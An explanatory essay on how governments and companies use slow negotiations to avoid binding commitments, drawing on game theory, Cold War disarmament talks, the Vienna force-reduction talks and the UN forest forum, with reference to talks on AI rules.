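# How slow talks are used to avoid binding commitments on AI

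## Why a party may want talks but no agreement

A government or company is stalling when it takes part in talks over rules but wants them to produce no binding result, and acts to prevent one. Critics have long complained of stalling in disarmament and environmental diplomacy, and now complain of it in talks on artificial intelligence (AI), where states have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The tactic seems puzzling at first, because a party that dislikes a proposed rule could simply refuse it. Talks take up staff and money, keep public attention on a subject the party would like to see dropped, and might produce the agreement it opposes.

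A government may want talks but no agreement largely to avoid the consequences of refusing. If it rejects a popular treaty outright, it takes the blame for the treaty's failure, and other governments may go ahead without it. By continuing to talk, it can delay both outcomes without taking on any obligations in the meantime.

A party that wants talks but no agreement avoids making a binding commitment, which is a promise whose breach has a defined legal consequence. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the party can break without legal consequence. For example, an AI company that pledges to test its models before release has made a voluntary commitment, which would become binding if a statute required the same tests and set a fine for skipping them. Breaking a pledge can still lose a company customers or goodwill, but the company decides how much that matters.

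Stalling is easy to confuse with good-faith slowness, in which a party delays but would accept some feasible agreement. Such a party may be waiting for a parliament to act or for a technical problem to be solved, or it may be bargaining hard. Open refusal means a party says publicly that it will not accept binding rules. It can block an agreement as surely as stalling can, but it deceives nobody, and the other parties can plan around it.

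For years, a party that is stalling can look the same from outside as one that is negotiating honestly but slowly. They differ in whether they would accept a workable agreement if one were offered, so it helps to specify exactly what each party prefers.

### Deadlock and the Prisoner's Dilemma

People usually attribute failed cooperation to distrust and model distrust with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the example here, two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain a weapons programme or keep building. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

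| Prisoner's Dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Countries A and B would each most like to build while the other holds back, and each most fears holding back while the other builds. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. They can't reach that better outcome without some means of trusting each other.

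In Deadlock, a party prefers mutual non-cooperation to mutual cooperation. In the simplest version only two rankings change places:

| Deadlock | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both countries build arms here too, so an observer who sees only the arms race cannot tell which preferences produced it. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) therefore treats arms races as the product of several different patterns of preferences, and examines how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation could make them less intense.

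In the Prisoner's Dilemma, inspections and penalties for cheating can raise both countries' payoffs from 2 to 3, but in Deadlock they would lower both from 3 to 2. Even a treaty that worked perfectly would then leave each country worse off by its own preferences, so better verification would not make either want it.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that coordinating policy cannot produce a mutual gain if even one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, a situation called Deadlock. He passed on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner to "think Deadlock" when seeing conflict, before asking why the parties missed a common interest. This is advice about which explanation to check first, and it doesn't establish that most failed talks are Deadlocks.

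Whether a party wants an agreement also depends on the terms. A government might be in Deadlock over a ban on some AI system and in a Prisoner's Dilemma over a duty to report accidents with it. Iklé and Leites (1961), in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, made this more precise by defining a negotiator's "Minimum Disposition" as the least favourable terms the negotiator would still prefer to no agreement. In their example, two sides, Blue and Red, are negotiating a disarmament treaty, and the only open question is the number of inspections. Blue wants many, and would rather have no treaty than one with fewer than about 12 or 13. Red wants few. If Red would accept up to 18, there are numbers that both sides prefer to failure. If Red's limit were 10, no number would be acceptable to both, however long they talked.

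Good-faith slowness here means that some feasible agreement would give the party more than its minimum. But Iklé and Leites also thought that minimums shift during talks, and that this shifting is the essence of negotiation. A Deadlock in the first year may be gone by the fifth because the facts have changed or because a government has come to accept what it once ruled out.

Deadlock explains why a party would refuse to sign an agreement, but not why it would attend the talks, because the payoff tables don't include talking as a move.

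### Negotiating for side effects

In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), the American strategist Fred Iklé defined negotiation as a process in which parties put forward explicit proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement". The word "ostensibly" allows for parties that have some other purpose. Iklé called the results they seek side effects, meaning results of the talks that do not depend on any agreement. Four of them are relevant to stalling.

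- **Propaganda.** A conference gives a government a stage on which to look reasonable and make its opponent look obstinate.
- **Intelligence.** The other side's proposals and objections reveal what it knows, what it fears and where its delegations disagree.
- **Contact.** Regular meetings keep a channel open that may be useful in a crisis.
- **Holding off action by others.** While talks are under way, third parties often put off sanctions, domestic laws or a rival treaty, because acting would seem to undermine the negotiation.

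The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Tools of Statecraft* (2008) summarises Iklé's account in harsher terms, and adds that a party may use talks to divide the other side's allies, or to take what it gains from partial agreements and then break its own commitments. On this reading, a diplomat's first job is to find out whether the two sides' aims are compatible, because a side that makes sincere proposals to an opponent interested only in side effects is heading for disaster.

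A party is stalling when it prefers no binding result and takes steps to prevent one. Side effects alone do not prove bad faith, since honest negotiators also gather information and try to impress outside audiences, and two hostile governments may reasonably value contact for its own sake.

Sometimes both sides benefit from talks that produce no agreement. A Cold War paper on the nuclear and space talks in Geneva, put online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), describes Western publics that feared nuclear weapons but also expected the Soviet Union to cheat on any treaty. Talks reassured them that someone was working on the problem, and the lack of a treaty spared them and their governments from deciding whether to trust Moscow. Negotiation without agreement therefore seemed "the best of all possible worlds". The Soviet side, the paper says, used the talks to divide Western governments from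 one another. This is one author's interpretation of other people's motives, and the Geneva talks did produce a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

For companies, the most important side effect of talks is probably that they hold off action by others. *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) uses the term "false negotiation" for bargaining with no intention of reaching agreement, usually in order to wait for a better position. The paper also tests its account in an experiment with students. In one of its examples, a company finds a regulator's demands too heavy and knows that the official's term is nearly over. The company expects a more lenient successor, so it doesn't want a deal now. But it can't leave the talks either, because the government might then pass harsher legislation or reach an agreement with a competitor.

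Negotiation scholars would say that the company is protecting its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", which is what it can expect to get without a deal. A good alternative normally lets a negotiator walk away, but the company's alternative is good only as long as it stays in the talks, so a successful staller has to obstruct and cooperate at the same time. Iklé and Leites had already described an easy way to do this, the "sham concession", in which a negotiator gives up a demand that the other side was never going to accept. Sincere bargainers make sham concessions too, so an outsider who sees one learns little about whether the negotiator wants a deal.

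The largest body of evidence comes from war. In *Words of War*, Min (2025) collected data on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found 189 rounds of negotiation, of which 49 led directly to the end of the fighting. The other 140 were not necessarily stalling, because Min defines sincerity by what the parties intend, and sincere talks can fail. The same parties can also be sincere in one round and insincere in the next. In July 1919 Polish and Soviet representatives met, failed to agree, and arranged to meet again in secret, which suggests that they wanted a settlement. Thirteen months later they met in Minsk, a day after a major offensive at Warsaw had begun. Both sides wanted to see how the battle would turn out, so they set preconditions that they expected the other to reject, and the talks collapsed within a week.

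Outside pressure seems to make parties more likely to negotiate without wanting an agreement. In Min's account, belligerents normally hesitate to ask for talks because the enemy may take the request as a sign of weakness. That hesitation fades when mediators and international bodies are urging everyone to negotiate, because agreeing to talk then looks like deference to them. Talks became much more frequent after 1945, when such pressure grew, and many brought no progress towards peace. War is an extreme setting, and a ministry negotiating over AI rules isn't waiting for the outcome of a battle, but the mechanism doesn't depend on violence. If outsiders punish parties that refuse to talk and reward those that attend, even parties that want no agreement will attend.

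### Two kinds of staller

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on a staller's second choice. Two parties attend the same talks, and each would get the following value per year from each of three situations.

| Invented yearly payoffs | Reluctant staller | Determined staller |
|---|---|---|
| Talks without agreement | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement | 2 | 1 |
| Walking out | 1 | 2 |

Both parties prefer talks without agreement to any other outcome, and each gets a total payoff of 30 from ten years of them. As long as talks without agreement remain possible, the two behave identically, so an observer could not tell them apart however long they watched.

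Now suppose the other parties make the talks less comfortable, for instance by imposing an interim duty during the negotiations. If the duty lowers the value of talking by 1.5 a year for each staller, talking is worth 1.5. The reluctant staller then signs, because agreement is worth 2 to it, while the determined staller openly refuses by walking out, which is also worth 2.

A deadline works more slowly. If the talks must end after five years, both stallers will talk for all five, because each year of talks is worth more to them than any alternative. The reluctant staller then signs and the determined staller leaves, each with a total of 25 over the ten years. If they expect the others to extend the deadline, it has no effect.

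Procedure can therefore change what the reluctant staller does, but it can only expose the determined staller, who prefers no agreement even when that means a public breach. To get the determined staller's signature, the others would also have to change what each outcome is worth to it. They could make refusal less attractive, say through trade restrictions that cut the value of walking out from 2 to 0.5, or offer something that makes agreement worth more. Trade restrictions alone would not be enough, because with talks still worth 3, a penalty on walking out only gives the determined staller another reason to keep talking.

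Exposing a party that is stalling is still useful, because once it has openly refused, the others can stop weakening the text to please it and may be able to move the negotiation to a body where it has no veto. But a treaty without the leading developer of a technology may achieve little, and the others would also lose the contact that Iklé counted among the side effects of negotiation. Keeping a determined staller in the talks can therefore be reasonable, provided the others know what they give up by doing so.

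Real parties do not always fit the table's categories. Iklé and Leites noted that a government is a collection of groups with partly conflicting interests, so its foreign ministry may be a reluctant staller while its defence ministry is a determined one. Such a government may not know what it would do under pressure until it is pressed.

### Why delay is worth more when technology moves fast

The invented payoffs stay the same every year, but in practice the world changes while the talks run, and some parties change it on purpose. Iklé and Leites listed altering the facts, such as through military advances during armistice talks, as one of a negotiator's main tools. They added that going without an agreement may hurt one side more than the other, in which case delay helps the side that is hurt less. In the Falklands War of 1982, for example, British forces were crossing the Atlantic while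 American and then United Nations mediators carried proposals between London and Buenos Aires. By the time the forces had arrived, Min recounts, the talks no longer mattered.

The faster a technology spreads, the more a party can gain by stalling talks to restrict it, even if the party does nothing else. Suppose a treaty would restrict some kind of AI system, 1,000 such systems are in use when talks begin, and the talks take three years. If the number grows by 5 per cent a year, the finished treaty has to deal with about 1,160 systems. If it doubles every year, the treaty has to deal with 8,000, along with the customers who rely on them and the investors who paid for them.

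Growth on that scale can also turn a reluctant staller into a determined one. Suppose that agreement is worth 2 a year to the reluctant staller at the start, and that this value falls by 0.3 each year because the party has more to give up. After four years agreement is worth 0.8, which is less than the 1 the party gets from walking out. A deadline in year five would therefore lead it to walk out, although it would have signed in the first year.

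The effect doesn't always run in that direction. A country that has caught up may want a rule it resisted while it was behind, and a serious accident could suddenly change what every party wants. A party may also have an honest reason to wait, since a rule written too early may regulate the wrong thing. Delay favours whoever prefers the existing situation. Where there is no rule, that is usually the party building AI, but if the talks are about relaxing an existing ban, the ban's supporters gain by dragging them out.

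### Consensus rule, mandate and fallback rule

How easily a party can stall depends a good deal on three features of the negotiating body.

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participant formally objects. In practice this often gives each participant a veto, so a party that wants to stall can do so without allies.

The mandate defines what the body may do, by when and with what legal result. If it provides only for discussion, or sets no date, a party can attend every meeting without coming any closer to an obligation. The extreme case is what the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls an empty institution, a body whose founding rules deny it any power to make or carry out policy.

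A fallback rule, which the parties fix in advance, takes effect if they miss a deadline. A party that stalls until time runs out then gets the fallback instead of no change, and it may like that less than a negotiated text. If the rule also applies to parties that walk out, it can push even a determined staller towards an agreement, so such a party will probably fight hardest over procedure, before the main talks begin.

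## Cold War disarmament talks, 1955 to 1990

Cold War archives partly reveal the preferences that a stalling government keeps hidden. The United States later released many of the papers in which its officials argued over whether they wanted a disarmament agreement, so historians can compare what American delegates proposed in the 1950s with what their own departments were telling the president.

From 1954 to 1957 the main negotiations took place in a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission. The subcommittee's members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Clemens and Griffiths (1965) explain in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* that the delegates met behind closed doors but understood that the full record would eventually become public. They were therefore speaking to later readers as well as to the other side.

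### The joker clause

The political scientist Joseph Nogee thought public opinion was the main reason the talks had lasted so long with so little result. Each side, he wrote in *The Diplomacy of Disarmament* (1960), needed a way to reject the other's plans without seeming to sabotage the talks. Each solved this problem by offering a popular plan that contained "at least one feature that the other side could not possibly accept", which Nogee called the "joker". When the other side rejected the plan because of the joker, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. Nogee and John Spanier returned to the subject in *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship* (1962).

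Nogee found "jokers", terms the other side was sure to reject, in both sides' proposals. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs under a system of international control. It also insisted that no great power could veto the punishment of violators, although the Soviet Union was known to defend its veto firmly. Nogee considered the demand unnecessary, because the Western powers could have acted against a violator in self-defence without the Security Council. The Soviet Union replied by calling for an immediate ban on atomic weapons with no workable way of checking compliance. The United States would have had to give up its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some.

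Jokers also make sham concessions easy. A government can put a joker in its proposal, take it out a year later, present the change as a concession, and add a new joker. Nogee used this to explain why the two sides often seemed to be getting closer but never reached agreement.

A joker is weak evidence of bad faith, though, because it looks like ordinary bargaining. Nogee accepted that some jokers may have been demands that governments meant to trade away, and that others may have come from unsettled arguments inside a government. He also wrote before the archives opened, so he had to infer the intention from the clause.

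Occasionally a document states the intention outright. A chronology in ICAAD's online archive records a 1954 suggestion, made on behalf of the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that the West could offer Moscow a halt to nuclear tests "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage". The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, accepted advice that November not to make the offer.

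### The Soviet offer of 10 May 1955

By the spring of 1955 the five delegations had been arguing for a year about how far to cut armies, when to ban nuclear weapons and who would check compliance. On 10 May the Soviet delegation suddenly accepted much of what the Western delegations had asked for. Clemens and Griffiths set out the differences before and after that date, which come down to five points.

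| Point in dispute | Western proposals, spring 1955 | Soviet plan of 10 May |
|---|---|---|
| Size of armies | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | Accepted |
| Nuclear ban | To begin after three-quarters of the cuts in conventional forces | Accepted |
| Control body | One body whose powers grow with each stage | Accepted |
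| Moving to the next stage | Only when the control body reports that it is ready | On a fixed timetable |
| Inspectors' access | Wherever their duties require | Only to specified sites |

The French delegate, Jules Moch, said "the whole thing looks too good to be true". His American colleague, James Wadsworth, was "gratified" that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas. The British minister Anthony Nutting told the House of Commons that the Soviet change of position was an important step forward, but that he could not yet tell whether the control body would have enough power (Hansard, 1955).

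His doubt was reasonable, because the Soviet paper admitted that a state could hide nuclear weapons and make new ones without any inspector finding out. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told his allies the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." Clemens and Griffiths see a contradiction in the plan, which called for complete nuclear disarmament while conceding that nobody could confirm it.

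The plan also required states to close their military bases abroad. Nogee read this as a demand to dissolve NATO, and counted it among the Soviet conditions that the West was bound to refuse. But Bulganin dropped both this clause and the two-year timetable ten weeks later, when he presented a revised plan at the Geneva summit in July. He replaced them with a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 troops for smaller countries, at a time when NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000.

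This looks like Nogee's pattern, with a new joker replacing an old one, but the demand could equally have been sincere. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union only fourteen years earlier, so the Soviet government had obvious reasons to want a small German army, whether or not the clause embarrassed anyone.

### The American reservation

The Western governments never tested how far Moscow would go. They used their majority to adjourn the subcommittee on 18 May, over Soviet protests, while they prepared for the summit. At Geneva their leaders did not mention the positions their delegates had defended that spring. President Eisenhower instead surprised the meeting by proposing "Open Skies", under which the two superpowers would exchange plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air.

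On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, told the subcommittee that the United States was placing a "reservation" on all its positions from before the summit, which meant it was no longer committed to terms that Moscow had accepted four months earlier. In 1956 Soviet delegates argued for armies of 1 to 1.5 million, but Stassen rejected the figure because the United States now wanted a limit of 2.5 million for itself and the Soviet Union. He said the West had offered the lower number under conditions that Moscow still refused. This was true of the conditions on inspection.

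Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower at Geneva that Open Skies was impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats Open Skies as a failed attempt at cooperation and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as a temporary success.

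The American ambassador to the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, seems to have thought of Open Skies as both propaganda and a serious offer. In August he urged Stassen to keep the talks focused on aerial inspection and give the allies no "chance to wriggle away" (Lodge, 1955, *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*). He also expected world opinion to pressure the Soviet Union into agreeing.

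In December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to confidence-building measures such as Open Skies and Bulganin's plan for ground control posts. In the later *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, Lodge asked Stassen to lift the reservation, calling it clumsy and damaging and saying that "we can get the same results" without it. He objected to the reservation as a device, but apparently did not want to return to the old terms.

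### What Washington wanted

In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified documents to argue that the United States did not favour an agreement in 1955. He concluded that the talks were a game of Deadlock rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. He also stressed domestic pressures to arm, which are missing from theories that treat each government as a single actor.

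The Defense Department's position strongly supports Iklé. *JCS and National Policy*, an official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes a paper that the department circulated in January 1955. The department considered the arms race less risky for the United States than any disarmament agreement then attainable. It still wanted the talks to continue, because they would expose the Soviet position to allies and neutral countries, and because American leadership would keep other Western governments from accepting a weak agreement. Both are side effects in Iklé's sense, and officials had written them down as reasons for a policy.

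It is less clear how far the Defense Department would go. When senior officials met on 4 January, Gerard Smith of the State Department asked whether they supported an idea he found in the Defense paper, which was to design a disarmament plan to be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, answered that he "would not buy such an approach", according to the *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955). General Herbert Loper, who by Smith's account had put the idea forward, denied that he wanted an insincere plan. Smith was describing a rival department's paper, and a State Department official wrote the minutes, so they are better evidence that American officials understood how a plan meant to be rejected would work than that Defense intended to propose one.

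Wilson still opposed the agreements that seemed attainable. On 28 June he sent Eisenhower a memorandum endorsing the Joint Chiefs' objections to Stassen's new disarmament plan. Evangelista notes that officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982 and released the full text only in July 1989, at his request. Anyone who needed the memorandum to judge whether the talks were being stalled or were merely slow would have had to wait 34 years for the full text.

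Eisenhower and Dulles disagreed with Wilson at a National Security Council meeting two days later, which counts against Evangelista's reading. Eisenhower thought proposing an arms freeze could at least show whether Moscow had changed its mind about inspection. Dulles warned that without some progress the United States might lose allies and overseas bases. Eisenhower then put off a decision and ordered another study. On this evidence, the president wanted a limited agreement while one of his departments preferred none, and the government placed its reservation in September before settling the argument.

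Evangelista's conclusion holds up better for the particular plan under discussion. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that on 26 May even Stassen, whose job was to find a workable policy, advised the United States to stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons. By then the US government had largely lost interest in the deal it had been defending in public, though some officials still wanted a smaller one.

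The other main objection concerns inspection. Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons in November that Moscow had "never accepted control" (Hansard, 1955). If he was right, there was no agreement for the United States to withdraw from. Inspection was also very difficult in practice, and months of study had not produced a system that Washington itself would accept. In October the Joint Chiefs estimated that one inspection plan would need 35,738 military personnel on the ground. Stassen's own plan called for 20,000 to 30,000 inspectors, but by late December he had turned against it because the inspectors would be virtual hostages in the Soviet Union.

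The demand for inspection was sincere, but it could also serve as a joker, a condition the other side was expected to reject. The Defense Department believed that a treaty without effective control would be disastrous and that Moscow would never allow such control. An official who held both beliefs could honestly press for inspection while feeling sure that no treaty would result.

Soviet intentions remain harder to judge. In a United Nations (1956) record, a Western delegate complains that Moscow had retreated from its proposals of 10 May, in part by dropping the link between nuclear and conventional disarmament. The retreat might show that the offer had been propaganda, or only that Moscow changed its approach after the United States withdrew. If Western governments had accepted the May terms on condition of real inspection, Moscow would have had to agree or refuse openly.

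### The Vienna talks and the Mansfield amendment

In the early 1970s the prospect of talks on cutting troops helped the American government avoid cutting them. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had argued since 1966 that the United States kept too many soldiers in Europe. In May 1971 he proposed an amendment to the bill extending the military draft that would have cut the American force in Europe from about 300,000 to 150,000 by the end of the year.

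NATO had been inviting the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to discuss mutual reductions since 1968. On 14 May 1971, with the Senate vote approaching, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev challenged the West in a speech in Tbilisi to start negotiating. The Nixon administration could now argue that Congress should not cut US forces unilaterally when Moscow might make concessions in return. On 19 May the Senate rejected the amendment by 61 votes to 36.

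Mansfield needed 13 of the 61 senators who voted against him to change sides, and nobody can say how many of the 61 Brezhnev influenced. Nixon had also recruited former secretaries of state and retired generals to lobby against the amendment, and some senators disliked so large a cut at such short notice. The pressure continued, and in September 1973 the Senate approved a 40 per cent cut in overseas forces, then reversed itself later the same day. A month later, formal talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna.

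It is unclear why Brezhnev agreed to troop talks, since a unilateral American withdrawal would apparently have suited him. He probably did so partly because he wanted a conference on European security, which Western governments had tied to progress on the talks. Soviet leaders may also have worried that a larger West German army would replace the departing Americans.

The talks covered forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to about 700,000 ground troops, which meant larger cuts for the Warsaw Pact. The Pact wanted cuts of roughly equal size, which would have preserved its lead, and it objected to the word "balanced" in the name of the talks.

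In 1976 the Warsaw Pact reported that it had 805,000 ground troops in the area, roughly 150,000 fewer than NATO estimated. Two years later the Pact accepted the principle of a common limit of 700,000, which would require it to withdraw 105,000 troops by its own count but about 255,000 by NATO's. If NATO's count was right and the Pact withdrew only 105,000, it would keep an advantage that the treaty was supposed to remove.

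Some of this disagreement may have been honest. Armies differ in which uniformed workers, trainees and support units they count as soldiers, and troops in barracks are harder to count by satellite than tanks. The Pact could have helped settle the matter by giving figures for individual units, but it would not supply the detail NATO wanted. As long as the question stayed open, neither alliance had to decide whether to make the cuts.

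In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting that the two sides agree on existing troop numbers before a first reduction. It proposed withdrawing 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops, followed by a three-year freeze. It also asked for 30 inspections a year on each side, which the Warsaw Pact rejected as excessive. A sceptic could say that NATO, having dropped the old obstacle, added a demand it expected the Warsaw Pact to refuse. But NATO also had more need of inspections without agreed troop numbers, so there was a practical reason for the demand.

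Both sides benefited from continuing the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks. American presidents could tell Congress that unilateral cuts would undermine the negotiators, and European members of NATO could use the same argument against cuts to their own forces. The Soviet Union could use the talks to press for limits on the West German army and to present itself as a supporter of disarmament without being bound by treaty to withdraw any troops. The talks ended in February 1989 with no agreement, and the United States still had about 300,000 troops in Europe.

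The talks helped to hold off the United States Senate, but NATO was not only stalling. It made proposals that it could have carried out, and its governments had a real reason to refuse equal cuts because they feared Soviet strength. By the mid-1970s the growth of Soviet forces had also weakened support for Mansfield's idea, regardless of what happened in Vienna.

### The treaty of 1990

The successor talks opened in Vienna in March 1989. Twenty months later, on 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also limited combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and gave the parties binding rights to inspect one another.

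The change in Soviet policy explains the speed of the new talks better than any change in procedure, because they also worked by consensus and each participant could still block a treaty. In 1986 Moscow accepted inspections of military exercises on its territory, with no right to refuse them. In 1987 it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which provided for its own inspectors and data exchanges. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops whatever the West did. The next month the Warsaw Pact published figures showing that it had almost twice as many tanks in Europe as NATO.

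The speed of the 1990 agreement does not show that technical difficulty had never been the obstacle, because its negotiators were working on a different problem from those of 1976. They limited equipment, which let them avoid the problem that had occupied Vienna for so long, and left troop numbers to a separate agreement in 1992, which was a voluntary commitment in the sense used here. Politics had also changed. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe during 1989, after which Hungary and Czechoslovakia wanted Soviet troops to leave. The figure of "under two years" also leaves out almost two years of preliminary talks on the mandate.

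Still, NATO had already asked for the withdrawal of 1,700 Soviet tanks in its first Vienna proposal in 1973, and both sides could have shifted the talks towards equipment years earlier if they had wanted a result. The technical difficulty was real, but it probably lasted so long because neither side was in a hurry to find a way around it.

Defenders of the Vienna years can point to what later negotiators inherited from them. Equal limits for each alliance had been under discussion since 1973. Officials had spent years arguing about what to count and how inspectors might check it, and NATO governments had learned to agree on a common position before presenting it. That experience presumably helped the later negotiators draft a treaty faster.

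This argument explains the speed of drafting well, but the timing of the agreement less well. Knowledge had built up over fifteen years without producing a treaty, and the breakthrough came soon after Gorbachev's policy changes. The 1987 missile treaty also suggests that negotiators could work out detailed inspections without waiting for the troop talks to finish.

In 1955 the Soviet premier, Bulganin, proposed a limit on German armed forces. Germany agreed to a limit of 370,000 in 1990, though in a separate negotiation, as part of the treaty on German unification. That makes it harder to dismiss Bulganin's proposal as only a "joker", a condition included to make the other side refuse.

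Technical disputes continued after the signing of the conventional forces treaty. The Soviet military had reassigned some army divisions to coastal defence and argued that the treaty's limits did not cover those divisions' equipment. Western governments delayed ratification, and in June 1991, seven months after the signing, Moscow agreed to count the equipment against its limits.

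## The United Nations forest talks, 1990 to 2007

In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), Radoslav Dimitrov argues that governments sometimes create empty institutions on purpose. One of his examples is the United Nations Forum on Forests, founded in 2000 after ten years of talks had failed to produce a treaty. He draws on 21 negotiating rounds that he observed, on forests and other subjects, and on interviews with 44 diplomats and policymakers.

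### Ten years without a treaty

In July 1990 the leaders of the G7 called for a global forest convention, which they hoped to have ready by 1992. Developing countries with large forests, including Malaysia and India, opposed it. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro instead produced a document whose title began "Non-legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles". From 1995 to 2000 governments continued the talks in two successive UN bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Forests and the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests. Neither produced a treaty, though together they produced 270 proposals for action, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–10 September 2004* (2004).

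Many governments opposed a treaty for reasons they were willing to state publicly. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported in *Thorny issue resurfaces* (2003) that developing countries feared the rich countries' proposals would serve the trade interests of northern wood producers. Developing countries also regarded forests as a national resource. A later UN resolution, ECOSOC's *Outcome of the sixth session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2006), reaffirms each state's "sovereign right to exploit their own resources" before it discusses forests. Dimitrov himself said in The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021) that environmental treaties become less necessary the less a problem crosses borders. Forests affect the world's climate and wildlife, but they stand inside national borders, so a government could sincerely doubt that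 it needed a treaty to manage them.

The United States had joined the G7's call for a forest treaty in 1990, but by the end of the decade it was a leading and open opponent of one. That opposition does not by itself explain why it then proposed a permanent forum to continue discussing forests.

### The last night in February 2000

At its final session, in New York, the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests had to decide what would replace it. Canada wanted full treaty negotiations. The United States, by Dimitrov's account, proposed the permanent forum instead. A week before the session ended, its two co-chairs put forward a draft that would have set up a "UN Forest Council", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2000* (2000). Co-chairs usually build such drafts from delegations' suggestions, so this is consistent with Dimitrov's account, but it suggests that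 the idea of a forum had wider support and was not just one government's scheme.

On the last night, the argument narrowed to how the new forum's mandate should refer to a treaty. The American negotiator would not accept the wording that treaty supporters wanted, and Australia offered a compromise. The resulting paragraph, reprinted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, FAO (2001), gives the forum five years to consider whether to recommend the "parameters of a mandate for developing a legal framework".

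Both sides could call this a victory, because treaty supporters had the words "legal framework" and a date, while their opponents had agreed only to consider the matter. The paragraph does not contain the words "convention", "negotiate" or "legally binding".

Even if the forum had done everything the paragraph asked on time, it would only have recommended the parameters of a mandate to its parent body, the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). ECOSOC would then have had to pass the recommendation to the General Assembly, which would have had to agree on a mandate before governments could start negotiating a treaty. Each government would still have had to ratify that treaty. A government that didn't want a treaty could oppose it at any of these steps without breaking a promise.

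### What the forum could not do

ECOSOC set up the forum on 18 October 2000 without a vote, according to the *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000). The mandate is much longer than the disputed paragraph and seems ambitious on a quick reading. The table compares some of the forum's tasks with the powers it would have needed to make governments act.

| Task in the mandate | Power the forum did not have |
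|---|---|
| Promote the earlier proposals for action | To require any government to carry them out |
| Develop policy through dialogue | To adopt binding rules |
| Monitor and assess progress | To inspect forests or penalise a government that does not report |
| Mobilise money and technology | To make governments pay |
| Consider a legal framework within five years | To open treaty negotiations |

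The forum's weak mandate was a bigger obstacle than the consensus rule. The resolution gave every member state voting rights, so on paper a majority could have outvoted the United States, but only to adopt a recommendation. If five years went by without a recommendation on a treaty, the only consequence would be a general review of the forum's effectiveness. The resolution asked the forum to finish one item "as a matter of priority", but this was apparently the item on finance and technology transfer, not the one on a legal framework.

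The forum could make recommendations and coordinate a partnership of international organisations that had budgets and staff. Whether it was strictly empty, meaning it had no power to make or carry out policy, depends on how broadly one defines policy. In an earlier article, *Hostage to Norms* (2005), Dimitrov called it "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers". That description fits the text well, except for "deliberately", which is a claim about motives.

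### Seven years to a non-binding agreement

The UN's *Programme of Work 2000-2005* left the treaty question to the last of the forum's five sessions. To prepare for it, the first session recommended in June 2001 that an expert group be set up. The second session discussed the group's terms of reference but put off a decision. The third session agreed on the terms in mid-2003, and Down To Earth then described the group as a step towards a legally binding instrument. The experts finally met for four days in September 2004.

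One of the group's co-chairs told the 68 experts that they were not there to negotiate. They listed options, including developing the existing arrangement and negotiating a convention or a protocol, but did not choose between them. In May 2005 the forum agreed on four global goals, such as reversing the loss of forest cover. On the legal question, it agreed in principle to negotiate the terms of reference for a voluntary code at some later date, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026). After five years, the forum had still not recommended the parameters of a mandate for a treaty.

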